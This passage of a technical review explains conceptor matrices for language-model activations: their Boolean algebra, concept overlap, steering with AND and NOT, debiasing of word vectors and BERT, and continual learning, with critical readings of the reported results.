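That repair breaks other laws. With β fixed at one half, the result depends on how three terms are grouped, and C OR 0 has lower gains than C because the average halves R. So neither version is fully Boolean, and the better choice depends on whether an experimenter wants to pool datasets or accumulate them.

Jaeger notes that two further laws, distributivity and absorption, fail for conceptors in general. Distributivity requires "a and (b or c)" to equal "(a and b) or (a and c)", but on one axis where all three gains are 0.5, the left side is 0.40 and the right side is 0.50. Absorption requires "a and (a or b)" to equal a, but with the same gains the result is 0.40 instead of 0.50.

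When a conceptor's gains are all exactly 0 or 1, most of the Boolean laws that fail for soft gains hold. Such a conceptor is an orthogonal projection, and Jaeger shows that for projections, AND gives the intersection of the two subspaces and OR gives the subspace they span together. The laws for "a and a", "a or a", "a and not a", "a or not a" and absorption then all hold.

The distributive law can still fail. If A, B and C are three different lines through the origin of a plane, then B OR C is the whole plane, so A AND (B OR C) is A. But A shares only the origin with B and only the origin with C, so (A AND B) OR (A AND C) is zero. The law holds if the three projections share a set of axes, because each axis then behaves like a separate true-or-false statement. Subspaces fitted to different concepts may not share axes, so an experimenter who combines three of them has to state the bracketing.

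### More general and more specific concepts

The operations also suggest a way to express that one concept includes another. Jaeger writes A ≤ B if B − A has no negative eigenvalues, which means that xᵀAx is at most xᵀBx for every activation x. He proves that this holds exactly when some conceptor D satisfies A OR D = B, and also exactly when some conceptor E satisfies B AND E = A. For example, "animal" includes "dog" in ordinary classification, since adding the other animals to the dogs gives all animals, and adding a restriction to "animal" gives back the dogs.

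In the worked example, neither C₁ nor C₂ is more general than the other, because each has the larger gain on one axis. Their OR is above both in the ordering, and their AND is below both.

However, the ordering mixes generality with strength. Widening a conceptor's aperture always moves it up the ordering, so the same 200 sentences produce a "more general" concept at α = 2 than at α = 1. C OR C also counts as more general than C. A ≤ B also requires the span of A to lie inside the span of B. A conceptor for cheerful film reviews and one for positive sentiment, fitted to separate small samples in thousands of dimensions, will almost never meet this condition, even if every cheerful review is positive. Building the general conceptor from the specific one with OR guarantees that the relation holds, so in that case it isn't evidence that the model itself has such a hierarchy.

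### What removing one concept costs another

Excluding a concept can damage others that use the same directions. To measure the risk, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues take the k strongest axes of each of two conceptors, put them in the columns of matrices U_A and U_B, and define

overlap = ‖U_AᵀU_B‖² / k,

where the squared norm is the sum of all squared entries. Overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. For two lines it is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so lines 60 degrees apart have an overlap of 0.25.

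The overlap is the average squared length that B's unit axes lose in a hard removal of subspace A. This removal applies I − P_A, where P_A = U_AU_Aᵀ. Each unit axis u of B has a part inside A, with squared length ‖U_Aᵀu‖², and a part perpendicular to A. Only the perpendicular part remains, and by Pythagoras its squared length is 1 − ‖U_Aᵀu‖². Averaging over the k axes of B gives 1 − overlap. If the overlap is 0.3, removing A takes away 30% of the average squared length of B's axes.

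The geometry paper measures overlap between three concepts with k = 20 and averages it over all layers of each model:

| Model | Sentiment and depression | Sentiment and politics | Depression and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

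Sentiment and depression overlap more with each other than either does with politics at all 168 layers in the five models. These results amount to far fewer than 168 independent confirmations, because neighbouring layers hold similar activations and all the measurements use the same 600 sentences. The greater overlap may instead come from similar wording. The sentiment examples include "I feel great today" and the depression examples include "Nothing interests me", both short statements about the speaker's state of mind, while one political example is "I support student debt relief".

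Even the low overlaps are well above chance. Two random 20-dimensional subspaces have an expected overlap of 20/d, which is between 0.005 and 0.010 in these models. Politics and sentiment in OLMo overlap about seven times as much. Some of the excess may come from directions along which activations vary in any collection of sentences, so the overlap between two sets of neutral sentences would be a better baseline than random subspaces.

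*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* reports slightly higher overlaps with k = 10: about 0.19 for sentiment and politics, 0.20 for politics and depression, and 0.34 for sentiment and depression. It claims that negating sentiment preserves at least 80% of the structure of each of the other two concepts. By the calculation above, this holds for politics but not for depression, which keeps only 66%.

The overlap between two subspaces doesn't determine how much AND keeps. Two ten-dimensional subspaces can have an overlap of 0.5 because they share five axes and are perpendicular on the other five, or because each of the ten axes in one is at 45 degrees to its counterpart in the other. Removing one subspace takes away the same amount of the other in both cases, but a hard AND keeps five dimensions in the first case and none in the second.

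The calculation assumes a hard removal of k equally weighted axes. A soft NOT with a wide aperture damps all 200 fitted axes, not just the strongest 20, so it can remove more of another concept than the table shows. With a narrow aperture, it may remove hardly anything.

### Negation as a steering method

Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, found a case where the second problem was severe. They tested a centred and scaled form of NOT,

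h′ = m + β(I − C)(h − m),

where m is the average activation of text that shows an unwanted trait and C is a conceptor fitted to the variation around that average. The combined factor on an axis is β(1 − g). At β = 2 it falls below 1 only if g exceeds 0.5.

They computed these factors for seven traits, such as sycophancy and apathy, in three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. At α = 0.05, which comes from Postmus and Abreu's GPT-J experiments, the largest gain of any conceptor was 0.17, so the smallest factor was 1.66. All 21 filters therefore amplified every direction, although their name suggests suppression, and they still did so at α = 0.1. At α = 0.2, four filters damped at least one direction, and at α = 2 all 21 did.

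To measure the matrix's effect on the text, Razdan and Balamurugan compared each filter with a control that kept m and β but set C to zero. They tested four traits in each of the three models, using 480 pairs of answers in total. Another language model rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. Across the twelve combinations of trait and model, keeping the matrix changed the average rating by between −4.75 and +5.25 points, and every confidence interval included zero. The wording still differed in 285 of the 480 pairs. A comparison with an unsteered model would not have separated the conceptor's effect from the effects of the centre and the scaling.

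This result covers only α = 0.05, since no text was generated at wider apertures. A wider aperture might not help, because C describes the directions along which examples of sycophantic text differ from one another, and these need not distinguish sycophantic text from other text.

Soft negation also can't erase a concept completely. A fitted gain is always below 1, so 1 − g is positive and I − C is invertible. A linear probe with adjusted weights can therefore undo the filter and get the same scores as before. Razdan and Balamurugan trained new probes after filtering and measured a balanced accuracy of 0.893, the same as without the filter. LEACE, a method designed to remove linear information, lowered the accuracy to 0.663 by deleting one direction, whereas deleting a random direction had no effect.

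### Steering towards two functions at once

Postmus and Abreu were the first to steer a language model with a combined conceptor. They built three composite tasks for GPT-J, each from two simpler functions. One task combined English-to-French translation with finding antonyms. They joined the conceptors of the two functions with AND and compared the result with the average of the two functions' steering vectors. They also fitted a conceptor and a steering vector directly to examples of each composite task to measure how well each method does without combining.

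Combining conceptors with AND beat the averaged vectors on all three tasks, but it beat the vector fitted to the composite task only on translation with antonyms. The conceptor fitted to the composite task beat that vector on all three. So fitting a conceptor directly looks safer when examples of the composite task are available, and AND is mainly useful when they are not.

It is unclear why an intersection should represent a composition of functions. AND keeps the directions that antonym prompts and translation prompts share. Because the fits are uncentred, the strongest of these may just be the average activation. AND also suppresses directions that only one of the two functions uses, but producing the French opposite of a word may require them.

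Comparisons with two simpler combinations would have made the result easier to interpret. The first applies the two filters in succession, which gives gains of 0.40 and 0.10 on the shared axes of the earlier example, not far from AND's 0.44 and 0.17. The second averages the conceptors, as Jaeger did to mix signals. Without these comparisons, we can't tell whether the Boolean formula matters or whether any mixture of two conceptors beats an average of two vectors.

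### Selecting one concept and excluding another

In May 2026, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested AND and AND-NOT on Gemma-2-2B-IT with multiple-choice questions. They paired politics with sentiment, and views on abortion with views on LGBTQ rights. For each pair they wrote 300 questions, each with four answers in random order. One answer expressed both concepts, two expressed one concept each, and the fourth was neutral. They measured the result by the probabilities of the answer letters, as in their test of the political conceptor.

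The table gives the average probability of the answer that each filter should favour:

| Filter | Target answer | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics AND sentiment | Both | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment alone | Sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Sentiment AND NOT politics | Sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Abortion AND LGBTQ rights | Both | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Abortion alone | Abortion only | 0.20 | 0.25 |
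| LGBTQ rights alone | LGBTQ rights only | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights | Abortion only | 0.20 | 0.27 |

AND-NOT gave the most encouraging results. In both pairs, excluding the second concept raised the average probability of the target answer more than the single conceptor did, by 0.05 for sentiment and 0.02 for abortion. The model's choices shifted more than these averages. The share of "sentiment only" answers rose from 27% to 36%, and that of "abortion only" from 19% to 30%.

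AND-NOT may not have excluded politics. When politics was negated, the "politics only" answer stayed close to its unsteered probability of 0.28, and the neutral answer fell from 0.20 to 0.12. That leaves about 0.27 for the answer with both concepts, compared with 0.26 before. The combined probability of the two answers with political content barely changed, and the extra probability on sentiment came from the neutral answer.

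In the other pair, the probability of "LGBTQ rights only" did fall, from 0.31 to 0.22. But successful exclusion should also lower the probability of the answer that mentions both topics, and the combined probability of that answer and the neutral one rose slightly, from 0.49 to 0.51.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues chose the two pairs to show that AND needs overlapping concepts. They compare an overlap of about 0.50 for abortion and LGBTQ rights at layer 15 with 0.19 for politics and sentiment. Their appendix gives both values at layer 15, as 0.53 and 0.28, so the contrast is smaller than it first appears. The steering results don't follow this contrast, since AND raised the probability of "both" by 0.06 in the low-overlap pair and by 0.05 in the high-overlap pair. The model did not choose "both" more often in the low-overlap pair, which supports their reading to some extent. But the pairs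 also differ in subject and in how the answers are phrased, and two pairs are too few to separate the effect of overlap from these differences.

The table shows only the best configuration of each filter, so selection inflates these figures too. With 300 questions, a choice share of 27% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so selection could plausibly produce much of the change for AND. It is less likely to explain the 9- and 11-point rises in choices under AND-NOT, though a proper test would need new questions with the settings fixed in advance.

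Another control would be to negate a conceptor fitted to unrelated sentences. NOT damps whatever varies across the examples a conceptor was fitted to, including sentence length and general phrasing, so negating an unrelated conceptor might also make the model's choice of "abortion only" clearer. The robot filter of Miao and colleagues combines success and failure conceptors in a similar way and has stronger behavioural results, but it would also benefit from this control.

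## Removing bias and protecting earlier learning

Researchers used negated conceptors for other purposes long before they tried them for steering. The negated conceptor, NOT C, damps the directions in which a set of vectors is large, so it can remove a subspace considered harmful, such as the one that holds gender associations in word vectors. It can also keep later training out of a subspace that a network still needs.

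### Common directions in word and sentence vectors

Before transformers, language software often gave each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Word2Vec, GloVe and fastText are collections of such vectors, and the cosine between two vectors serves as a measure of word similarity. In 2018 Mu and Viswanath found that the strongest principal components of these vectors largely reflect word frequency, which has little to do with meaning. They removed the top two or three completely.

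Liu, Ungar and Sedoc (2018), in *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation*, replaced this hard removal with a soft one. They fitted an uncentred conceptor with an aperture of 2 to the vectors of common words and multiplied every word vector by I − C. At that aperture, the four-point cloud from the first section shrinks from 2 to 0.12 units along one diagonal and from 0.5 to 0.25 along the other. Its longest axis becomes its shortest, so an axis that mostly reflects word frequency no longer dominates the cosines.

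They compared the cosines with human ratings of word similarity on seven benchmarks. On SimLex, which separates similar words from merely associated ones such as "coffee" and "cup", the rank correlation for GloVe was 0.41 without a filter, 0.45 after hard removal and 0.49 after negation. Negation gave the best result in 12 of 14 comparisons across GloVe and Word2Vec. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of softness, because the conceptor also damps axes beyond the top two or three.

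The benefit was smaller when a network could adapt to the vectors. In text classification, negation and hard removal gave equivalent results, and Liu and colleagues point out that a trained classifier can in principle absorb either filter into its weights. But a system that tracks what a user wants, trained on only 600 dialogues, improved from 90.3% to 92.4% accuracy with negated GloVe vectors. Neither filter produced a visible gain with FastText.

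Sentence vectors have a similar problem. Averaging word vectors is a simple way to represent a sentence, but it strengthens whatever the words have in common. An established remedy removes the first principal component of these averages. *Correcting the Common Discourse Bias in Linear Representation of Sentences using Conceptors* (Liu, Sedoc and Ungar, 2018) instead negates a conceptor fitted to the words in the dataset and a list of stop words such as "the". The paper reports that stop words span the entire space, so a hard projection away from that span would leave nothing. Negating the conceptor worked better than removing the first component on medical sentence pairs from a challenge, but the evidence is thin because the published results are a bar chart for the challenge's training data.

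### Gender and race in word vectors

To remove a social bias, one fits the conceptor to a list of words about the group. Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, tried three lists for gender. The first had pronouns and family terms, such as "he", "she", "uncle" and "aunt". The second added words such as "prince" and "hostess", and the third contained first names. They also combined the lists, once by fitting a single conceptor to all the words and once by fitting one conceptor per list and joining the three with OR.

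The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures bias using cosine similarity. In one version, the score of each career or family word is its average similarity to male names minus its average similarity to female names. The effect size is the difference between the average scores of career words and family words, in standard deviations. Zero means no measured association, and a positive value means career words are more strongly associated with male names, relative to female names, than family words are.

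The table compares the OR conceptor with hard removal, a method Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed in 2016 that finds a gender direction from word pairs such as "he" and "she" and deletes it. Hard removal used the first list.

| Test | Word vectors | Unfiltered | Hard removal | Negated conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career / family | GloVe | 1.78 | 1.24 | −0.51 |
| | Word2Vec | 1.81 | 1.55 | 0.84 |
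| | fastText | 1.67 | 1.45 | 0.24 |
| Maths / arts | GloVe | 1.09 | −0.53 | −0.48 |
| | Word2Vec | 1.00 | −1.09 | −0.47 |
| | fastText | 1.19 | 0.18 | −0.46 |
| Science / arts | GloVe | 1.34 | −0.46 | 0.60 |
| | Word2Vec | 1.16 | −0.46 | 0.09 |
| | fastText | 1.48 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The conceptor's score was closer to zero in six of the nine cases. Its advantage was clearest on careers and family, but the word list may have helped. The first list consists largely of family terms, and the conceptor is fitted to the words themselves rather than to the differences between male and female words. Negating it may therefore weaken the meaning "family" along with gender. In GloVe, a conceptor fitted to the first list alone cut the career/family score from 1.78 to 0.13 and left maths/arts almost unchanged, at 1.04. But it also lowered science/arts to −0.20, so the loss of family meaning can't be the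 whole explanation.

Karve and colleagues generally got better results by joining the lists with OR than by fitting one conceptor to all the words. One likely reason is that OR gives each list the same weight, whereas names dominate a merged list because they vastly outnumber pronouns. OR also removes more, since joining three similar lists has about the same effect as widening the aperture by √3. Fitting one conceptor to the merged list with a wider aperture would show which of these two differences matters.

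The race test measured whether European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were. After debiasing with a conceptor fitted to both sets of names, the effect size fell from 1.35 to 0.69 in GloVe, but in Word2Vec it moved further from zero, from −0.27 to −0.55.

Removing gender from the word vectors did little harm to their performance on word-similarity benchmarks. Across seven benchmarks and three sets of vectors, correlations with human ratings changed by between −5 and +6 points out of 100. The gains probably come from damping the same common directions that were damped in the 2018 work, since gendered words share those directions too.

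The method was unreliable on BERT, an early transformer that computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word. On careers and family, the OR conceptor only lowered the effect size from 1.21 to 0.97. On science and arts, it changed the effect size from −0.91 to 0.97, which reversed the bias and left it about as large.

### BERT and GPT

Two of the same researchers later disputed that negative result in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc, 2022). The paper attributes it to a poor selection of words and also corrects errors in the code. Its three gender lists have 22, 388 and 7,578 words. The researchers collected the vectors of these words from sentences in a text corpus, dropped words with outlying vectors, combined the lists with OR and negated the result. They used an aperture of 1.

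They measured bias with SEAT, a version of WEAT that places the words in simple sentences, and averaged the absolute effect sizes of six gender tests. GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, measured general performance. These are the results for BERT:

| Method | SEAT | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 77.7 |
| Negated conceptor on the output | 0.311 | 79.5 |
| Negated conceptors in every layer, with further training | 0.280 | 76.7 |
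| Hard removal of one component | 0.434 | 77.8 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 0.204 | 76.8 |

Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to recognise gender, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. It gave the lowest SEAT score, plausibly because it targets what separates the groups, whereas the conceptor also captures what the gendered words have in common.

The 0.311 is somewhat optimistic, since Yifei and colleagues chose the corpus and the word filter using the same SEAT tests. Their default setting, which uses all the words and the Brown Corpus (a mixed-genre collection), gave 0.358. With sentences from Reddit, the same word lists gave 0.523. The default setting lowered GPT-J's score only from 0.940 to 0.833. In GPT-2, it reversed the strongest association, from −0.51 to 0.49.

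The apparent improvement on GLUE comes mostly from one task, WNLI, where the score rose by 11 points. The average gain on the other eight tasks is 0.6. WNLI scores fell by eight or nine points in GPT-2 and GPT-J, so the task seems too noisy to support a claim of better understanding. The models were also trained for three epochs on each task after the filter was in place. As with text classification, this training could have compensated for the filter, so a stable GLUE score does not show that the filter removed only gender.

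One variant places a negated conceptor after each layer of BERT and continues training on Wikipedia. Inserting the conceptors without any training lowered the SEAT score to 0.336, and training lowered it further to 0.280. When Yifei and colleagues put the trained weights back into a BERT without conceptors, the score was 0.592, close to the original, so training had hardly changed the bias in the weights themselves. The score also rose again later in training, perhaps because the model was relearning the biased associations from the text.

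#### Two biases at once

Some biases concern combinations of identities, such as being both African American and female. Yifei and colleagues combined a gender conceptor and a race conceptor with AND, then negated the result. On five tests of such biases, this lowered the average effect size from 0.673 to 0.434, while the race conceptor alone lowered it only to 0.635. The paper reports an average of 0.613 for the gender conceptor alone, but the five scores it lists for that conceptor are identical to those for race and also average 0.635.

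This result is hard to reconcile with the algebra. An AND conceptor never passes more of any direction than either of its inputs, so its negation removes no more than NOT gender or NOT race does, yet it lowered the combined bias more. The paper also describes the method inconsistently, with OR in one passage where the algorithm has AND. OR is the natural choice for removing both biases, and Karve and colleagues recommend it for that purpose. The race list has only eight words, including "african", "asian" and "europe".

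### From association tests to behaviour

Information can remain in the vectors even when they score low on an association test. The test's effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the spread of the individual scores. Damping a gender axis therefore lowers the effect size only once accidental differences between words make up much of that spread. A classifier trained on the filtered vectors can ignore those differences and amplify the damped axis again, as the new probes did in Razdan and Balamurugan's experiment. Karve and colleagues warn that WEAT can miss remaining bias and recommend tests on practical tasks.

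Yifei and colleagues ran one such test on WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to someone with a named occupation. In half of them the pronoun matches the stereotype, as when "her" refers to a nurse, and in the other half it doesn't. The first four columns of numbers are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100. The stereotype gap is the average difference in score between matching and non-matching sentences, and the gender gap is the average difference between male and female pronouns.

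| BERT | Male, match | Male, no match | Female, match | Female, no match | Stereotype gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 66.4 | 58.9 | 31.8 | 17.0 | 11.2 | 38.3 |
| Negated conceptor | 69.5 | 48.1 | 52.8 | 20.1 | 27.0 | 22.3 |
| Filters in every layer, trained | 41.0 | 39.3 | 57.6 | 56.6 | 1.4 | 17.0 |

The negated conceptor halved the SEAT score but more than doubled the stereotype gap. The model became much better at linking female pronouns to stereotypically female jobs, but hardly better at linking them to other jobs. Yifei and colleagues call the increase acceptable because the two gaps tend to trade off against each other. But the gap that widened is the one closer to what the career and science tests are meant to measure.

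The trained variant did better, closing the stereotype gap almost completely. (The paper prints 4.1 for this gap, but its own F1 scores give 1.4.) However, the gender gap reversed, so the model now handles female pronouns better than male ones. This filter does change behaviour, but it also lowered the model's scores on male pronouns by about 20 points or more. The two versions' SEAT scores, 0.311 and 0.280, would not have predicted the difference in behaviour.

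### Storing new patterns in unused directions

Networks that learn tasks one after another tend to forget the earlier ones, because training on a new task overwrites weights that the old tasks depend on. Researchers call this *catastrophic interference*. In 2014, Jaeger addressed it in reservoirs by recording which directions the stored patterns occupy and writing each new pattern into the remaining directions.

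He and Jaeger (2017), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference by Conceptors*, restate the method for any linear map W that should turn inputs x into targets y. In a reservoir, x is the activation and y can be the effect of the input signal that the network has to imitate. After j − 1 tasks, the used space is

A = C₁ OR C₂ OR … OR Cⱼ₋₁,

and the free space is F = NOT A. For task j, the method calculates what the existing map gets wrong, t = y − Wx, and fits a correction to predict t from the filtered input Fx by ridge regression. It adds this correction to W, then joins Cⱼ to A. The old data are no longer needed.

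In a simple example, the first task has one input, (1, 0), with target 3. The map W = (3, 0) solves it using the first axis. Suppose F then blocks that axis completely. The second task has input (1, 1) and target 5. The existing map gives 3, so the correction must add 2 using only the second coordinate. W becomes (3, 2), which solves both tasks. If the second input were (1, 0.1), the correction would need a weight of 20, which the ridge penalty discourages. If it were (1, 0), the method could not learn the second task.

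The quota of A, its average gain, measures how much of the memory is in use. A new pattern that resembles the stored ones adds little to it, because its activations already lie mostly in A. This similarity saves space if the old map also gives nearly the right output for those activations, but it becomes an obstacle when similar inputs require different outputs.

### Filtering the gradients of a deep network

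He and Jaeger extended this to networks with several layers, under the name *conceptor-aided backpropagation*. Standard training changes the weights W between two layers in proportion to e bᵀ, where b is the activation of the lower layer and e is the error signal at the upper one. Their rule filters b first:

W ← W − η[e(Fb)ᵀ + 2ρ(W − W_old)].

Here η is the step size, W_old holds the weights at the end of the previous task, and ρ sets the penalty for moving away from them. Every layer has its own F. After training on a task, the method runs the task's data through the network once more, fits a conceptor to each layer's activations, and joins it to A.

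The rule protects old tasks because the change in W acts on an old activation b_old through the product (Fb)ᵀb_old, which equals bᵀ(Fb_old). If b_old lies in the used space, Fb_old is close to zero, so the layer's output for b_old stays nearly the same. The forward pass doesn't use the filter, so the network runs at its normal speed after training.

They tested this in two ways on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In the disjoint version, a network learns the digits 0 to 4, then 5 to 9, and must classify all ten at the end. Conceptor-aided backpropagation averaged 94.9% accuracy over ten runs. Published figures for two other methods were 94.1% for incremental moment matching and 52.7% for elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Those methods ran on a larger network with a different activation function, so the 0.8-point lead over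 incremental moment matching is weak evidence of an advantage, but the lead over elastic weight consolidation is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

In the permuted version, each task shuffles the pixels of all the images in its own fixed way. After training on ten such tasks in sequence, a network with 100 hidden neurons had an average accuracy of 95.2%. It also did better than elastic weight consolidation as run by He and Jaeger, though they caution that their settings for that method may have been far from its best. The second task raised the quota of the input layer by 0.1 and the tenth by only 0.03, because less and less of each new task fell into free space. He and Jaeger's conference version, *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference using Conceptor-Aided Backpropagation*, also reports better results than two other methods on both versions of the benchmark.

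The disjoint version is harder for this method, even though it has only two tasks, because its two sets of images are more alike. On Jaeger's similarity measure, where 1 means that two clouds have the same shape, the conceptors for the images of 0 to 4 and 5 to 9 score about 0.95, compared with about 0.3 for original and shuffled images. When the network learns its second set of digits, it can correct its errors using only what remains of each image after filtering, which is barely legible.

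The network still got 94.9% right, which suggests that weak directions can hold enough information to tell digits apart. Some of the learning may also have come through the protected directions, because the filter is soft. With the aperture of 9 used here, it still passes about 2% of the gradient along an axis where the old inputs have a mean square of 0.5. Testing a hard version of F would separate the two explanations.

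Liu, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Continual Learning for Sentence Representations Using Conceptors*, applied incremental updating to sentence vectors. Their encoder receives one collection of text after another and should represent new kinds of text well without getting worse on the old. It starts from features that don't depend on any particular collection, then updates itself with Boolean operations on conceptors. They report that, in tests of sentence similarity, it learned from new collections and still performed well on earlier ones. OR suits this task because the order of the collections doesn't affect its result.

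### What the subspace has to contain

To protect an old task, the subspace has to contain the directions that the task's activations occupy. If it is too small, the network forgets the task, and if it is too large, the network runs out of free directions for new tasks too soon. The second-moment matrix measures where activations lie, which is what protection requires, and accuracy on old tasks shows whether the fit was good enough. Nobody has to know what the axes mean, so a conceptor can protect what the network learned from a set of shuffled digits even though the images look like noise to a person.

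Removing a bias is harder, because the subspace has to contain everything that later processing could use to tell the groups apart, and as little else as possible. A conceptor fitted to gendered words finds where those words lie, so it may damp a strong axis they all share and leave a weak one that separates male from female. The digit experiment suggests that weak axes can be informative enough to matter. Here too, the individual axes don't need names, but together they have to match a distinction people have drawn. The size of the activations along an axis doesn't show whether the axes match it.

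## How the training examples determine the subspace and its size

A conceptor's axes are the directions in which its training examples vary, so "the conceptor for sentiment" refers to a particular matrix only once we specify the examples. Positive sentences differ from negative ones and from plain factual ones in different ways, so the two comparisons produce different subspaces.

### Three fits for the same concept

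In the geometry paper, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues separate three ways of choosing the examples. They wrote several versions of a sentence on each of 24 topics per concept, and the versions about a film show the difference:

| Fit | Examples | Film sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pole | One pole | "I found the film wonderfully engaging." |
| Bipolar | Both poles | The same, with "I found the film painfully dull." |
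| Unipolar | One pole and a reference without the concept | The same, with "I watched the film in the evening." |

A unipolar fit also requires choosing a reference. The reference can leave feelings out, as the sentence about the evening does, or state that strong feelings were absent, as in "I had no strong feelings about the film". In the depression set, the target sentence "My usual hobbies have lost all their appeal" has comparators that describe ordinary functioning (the hobbies interest the speaker as much as before), explicit absence of that loss (they "have not lost their ordinary appeal") and flourishing (they bring "excitement and delight").

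The choice of comparison examples can greatly change the resulting direction. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures how positive a sentence is and the second measures how emotional it is. Positive sentences average (1, 3), negative ones (−1, 3) and factual ones (0, 0). The bipolar mean difference, positive minus negative, is (2, 0), which reflects only positivity. The unipolar one, positive minus factual, is (1, 3), which mostly reflects emotion. The squared cosine between them is only 0.1, although either could be labeled "sentiment".

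Researchers use all of these comparisons. Postmus and Abreu fitted their antonym conceptor to a single pole. Braun notes that most steering methods learn from pairs in which the second text shows either the opposite of the target or its absence. In one of his examples, the first speaker is happy because it is sunny and the second is not happy because it is raining, so the texts differ in weather as well as mood. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compares each of eight emotions with the average of the other seven. This cancels whatever all the emotions share, so the difference would contain little of the "emotional" coordinate in the example above.

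### What pooling adds to a filter

Pooling means fitting one conceptor to two groups of examples together. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues worked out exactly how the result differs from two separate filters. Let R₊ and R₋ be the covariances of the poles, each around its own mean, and let p and q be their weights, which add up to 1. The covariance of the pooled examples is

R_pool = R_w + pq δδᵀ, with R_w = pR₊ + qR₋.

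The first term is the average spread within the poles. The second appears because the pooled mean lies between the two pole means. The positive mean is offset from it by qδ and the negative mean by −pδ, so the weighted average of the squared coefficients is pq² + qp², which equals pq.

The pooled conceptor then splits into three parts:

C_pool = (pC₊ + qC₋) + D + J.

The part in brackets is the *average pole filter*, the weighted average of the two conceptors fitted separately.

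D is the *mean-separation term*, which is the change in the conceptor when pq δδᵀ joins R_w:

D = λpq / (1 + pq δᵀA⁻¹δ) · (A⁻¹δ)(A⁻¹δ)ᵀ, with A = R_w + λI.

The mean difference δ between the poles adds a rank-one term to the conceptor, which raises the gain along a single direction, A⁻¹δ, where A is the within-pole covariance plus λI. This direction is the mean difference with less weight on axes where the examples within each pole vary widely. If δ = (2, 2), the within-pole covariance has eigenvalues 9 and 1 along the two axes, and λ = 1, then A⁻¹δ = (0.2, 1), so the extra gain is almost entirely along the second axis.

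J is the *covariance-shape term*, the conceptor of R_w minus the average pole filter. It is zero only if the two poles have the same covariance. Otherwise it raises gains, because r/(r + λ) flattens out as r grows, so its value at the average of several inputs is at least the average of its values at those inputs. Unlike D, J can involve many directions and can be non-zero even if the two means coincide.

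For a worked case, take R₊ with eigenvalues 3 and 1 on the two coordinate axes, R₋ with 1 and 3, δ = (2, 0), equal weights and λ = 1:

| Part | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Positive pole alone | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| Negative pole alone | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Average pole filter | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Shape term | +0.042 | +0.042 |
| Mean term | +0.083 | 0 |
| Pooled conceptor | 0.750 | 0.667 |

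Both eigenvalues of the averaged covariance are 2, so both gains are 0.667, which is 0.042 more than the gain of the average pole filter. The separation of the means adds ¼ · 2² = 1 to the first eigenvalue, which raises it to 3 and its gain to 3/(3 + 1) = 0.750.

The decomposition is exact, but sampling alone can make the shape term non-zero, so a non-zero term doesn't show that positive and negative sentences vary in different ways. Suppose we split 200 positive sentences at random into two groups of 100. In thousands of dimensions, each group spans mostly its own directions, so the two covariances differ. If only one group reaches an axis, and its covariance has an eigenvalue of 4 there, then with λ = 1 the average filter has a gain of 0.40 on that axis and the filter for the averaged covariance has a gain of 0.67. The shape term is then 0.27, even though both groups come from the same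 set of sentences. Computing the term for such random splits would show how much of it comes from sampling.

The formula also assumes that fitting subtracts the pooled mean. The pooled conceptors in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* are uncentred, so the average activation also contributes to them.

### How well pooled filters reconstruct new contrasts

To test the three parts, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used texts in natural groups: 1,400 reviews from Amazon, IMDb and Yelp, 196 sentences on fourteen aspects of depression, and 994 tweets for or against five political topics. They fitted the filters on all groups but one, computed the mean difference δ for the group left out, and measured the reconstruction error

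‖Mδ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖²,

where M is the filter. The error is 0 if the filter returns δ unchanged and 1 if it deletes it. These are some results from the middle layer, with λ equal to the average eigenvalue of R_pool:

| Model and data | Average pole filter | With mean term | With shape term | Full conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 0.249 | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-2-2B, depression | 0.327 | 0.253 | 0.230 | 0.173 |
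| Gemma-2-2B, political stance | 0.209 | 0.207 | 0.179 | 0.177 |
| OLMo-3-7B, sentiment | 0.335 | 0.271 | 0.214 | 0.165 |

Across five models, three datasets, two layers and three values of λ, the full conceptor had a lower error than each of the three reduced filters in all 270 comparisons. The mean term contributed more than the shape term for sentiment in four of the five models, while the shape term contributed more for political stance in all five. The stance result may be due to the labels, because the "favour" group mixes support for abortion rights, atheism, feminism and Hillary Clinton. The difference between favour and against therefore probably points in a different direction for each topic.

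The lower error in every comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because both added terms can only raise gains, and a filter that passes more is closer to the identity matrix, which reconstructs everything perfectly. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues point out that the algebra doesn't guarantee a lower error for every possible vector. It does make one likely whatever the examples mean, so they ran two controls.

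The first scales all four filters down to the same total gain. The pooled conceptor then had the lower error in 137 comparisons and the higher error in 133, which is no better than chance. Its advantage in the main test therefore came largely from its higher total gain.

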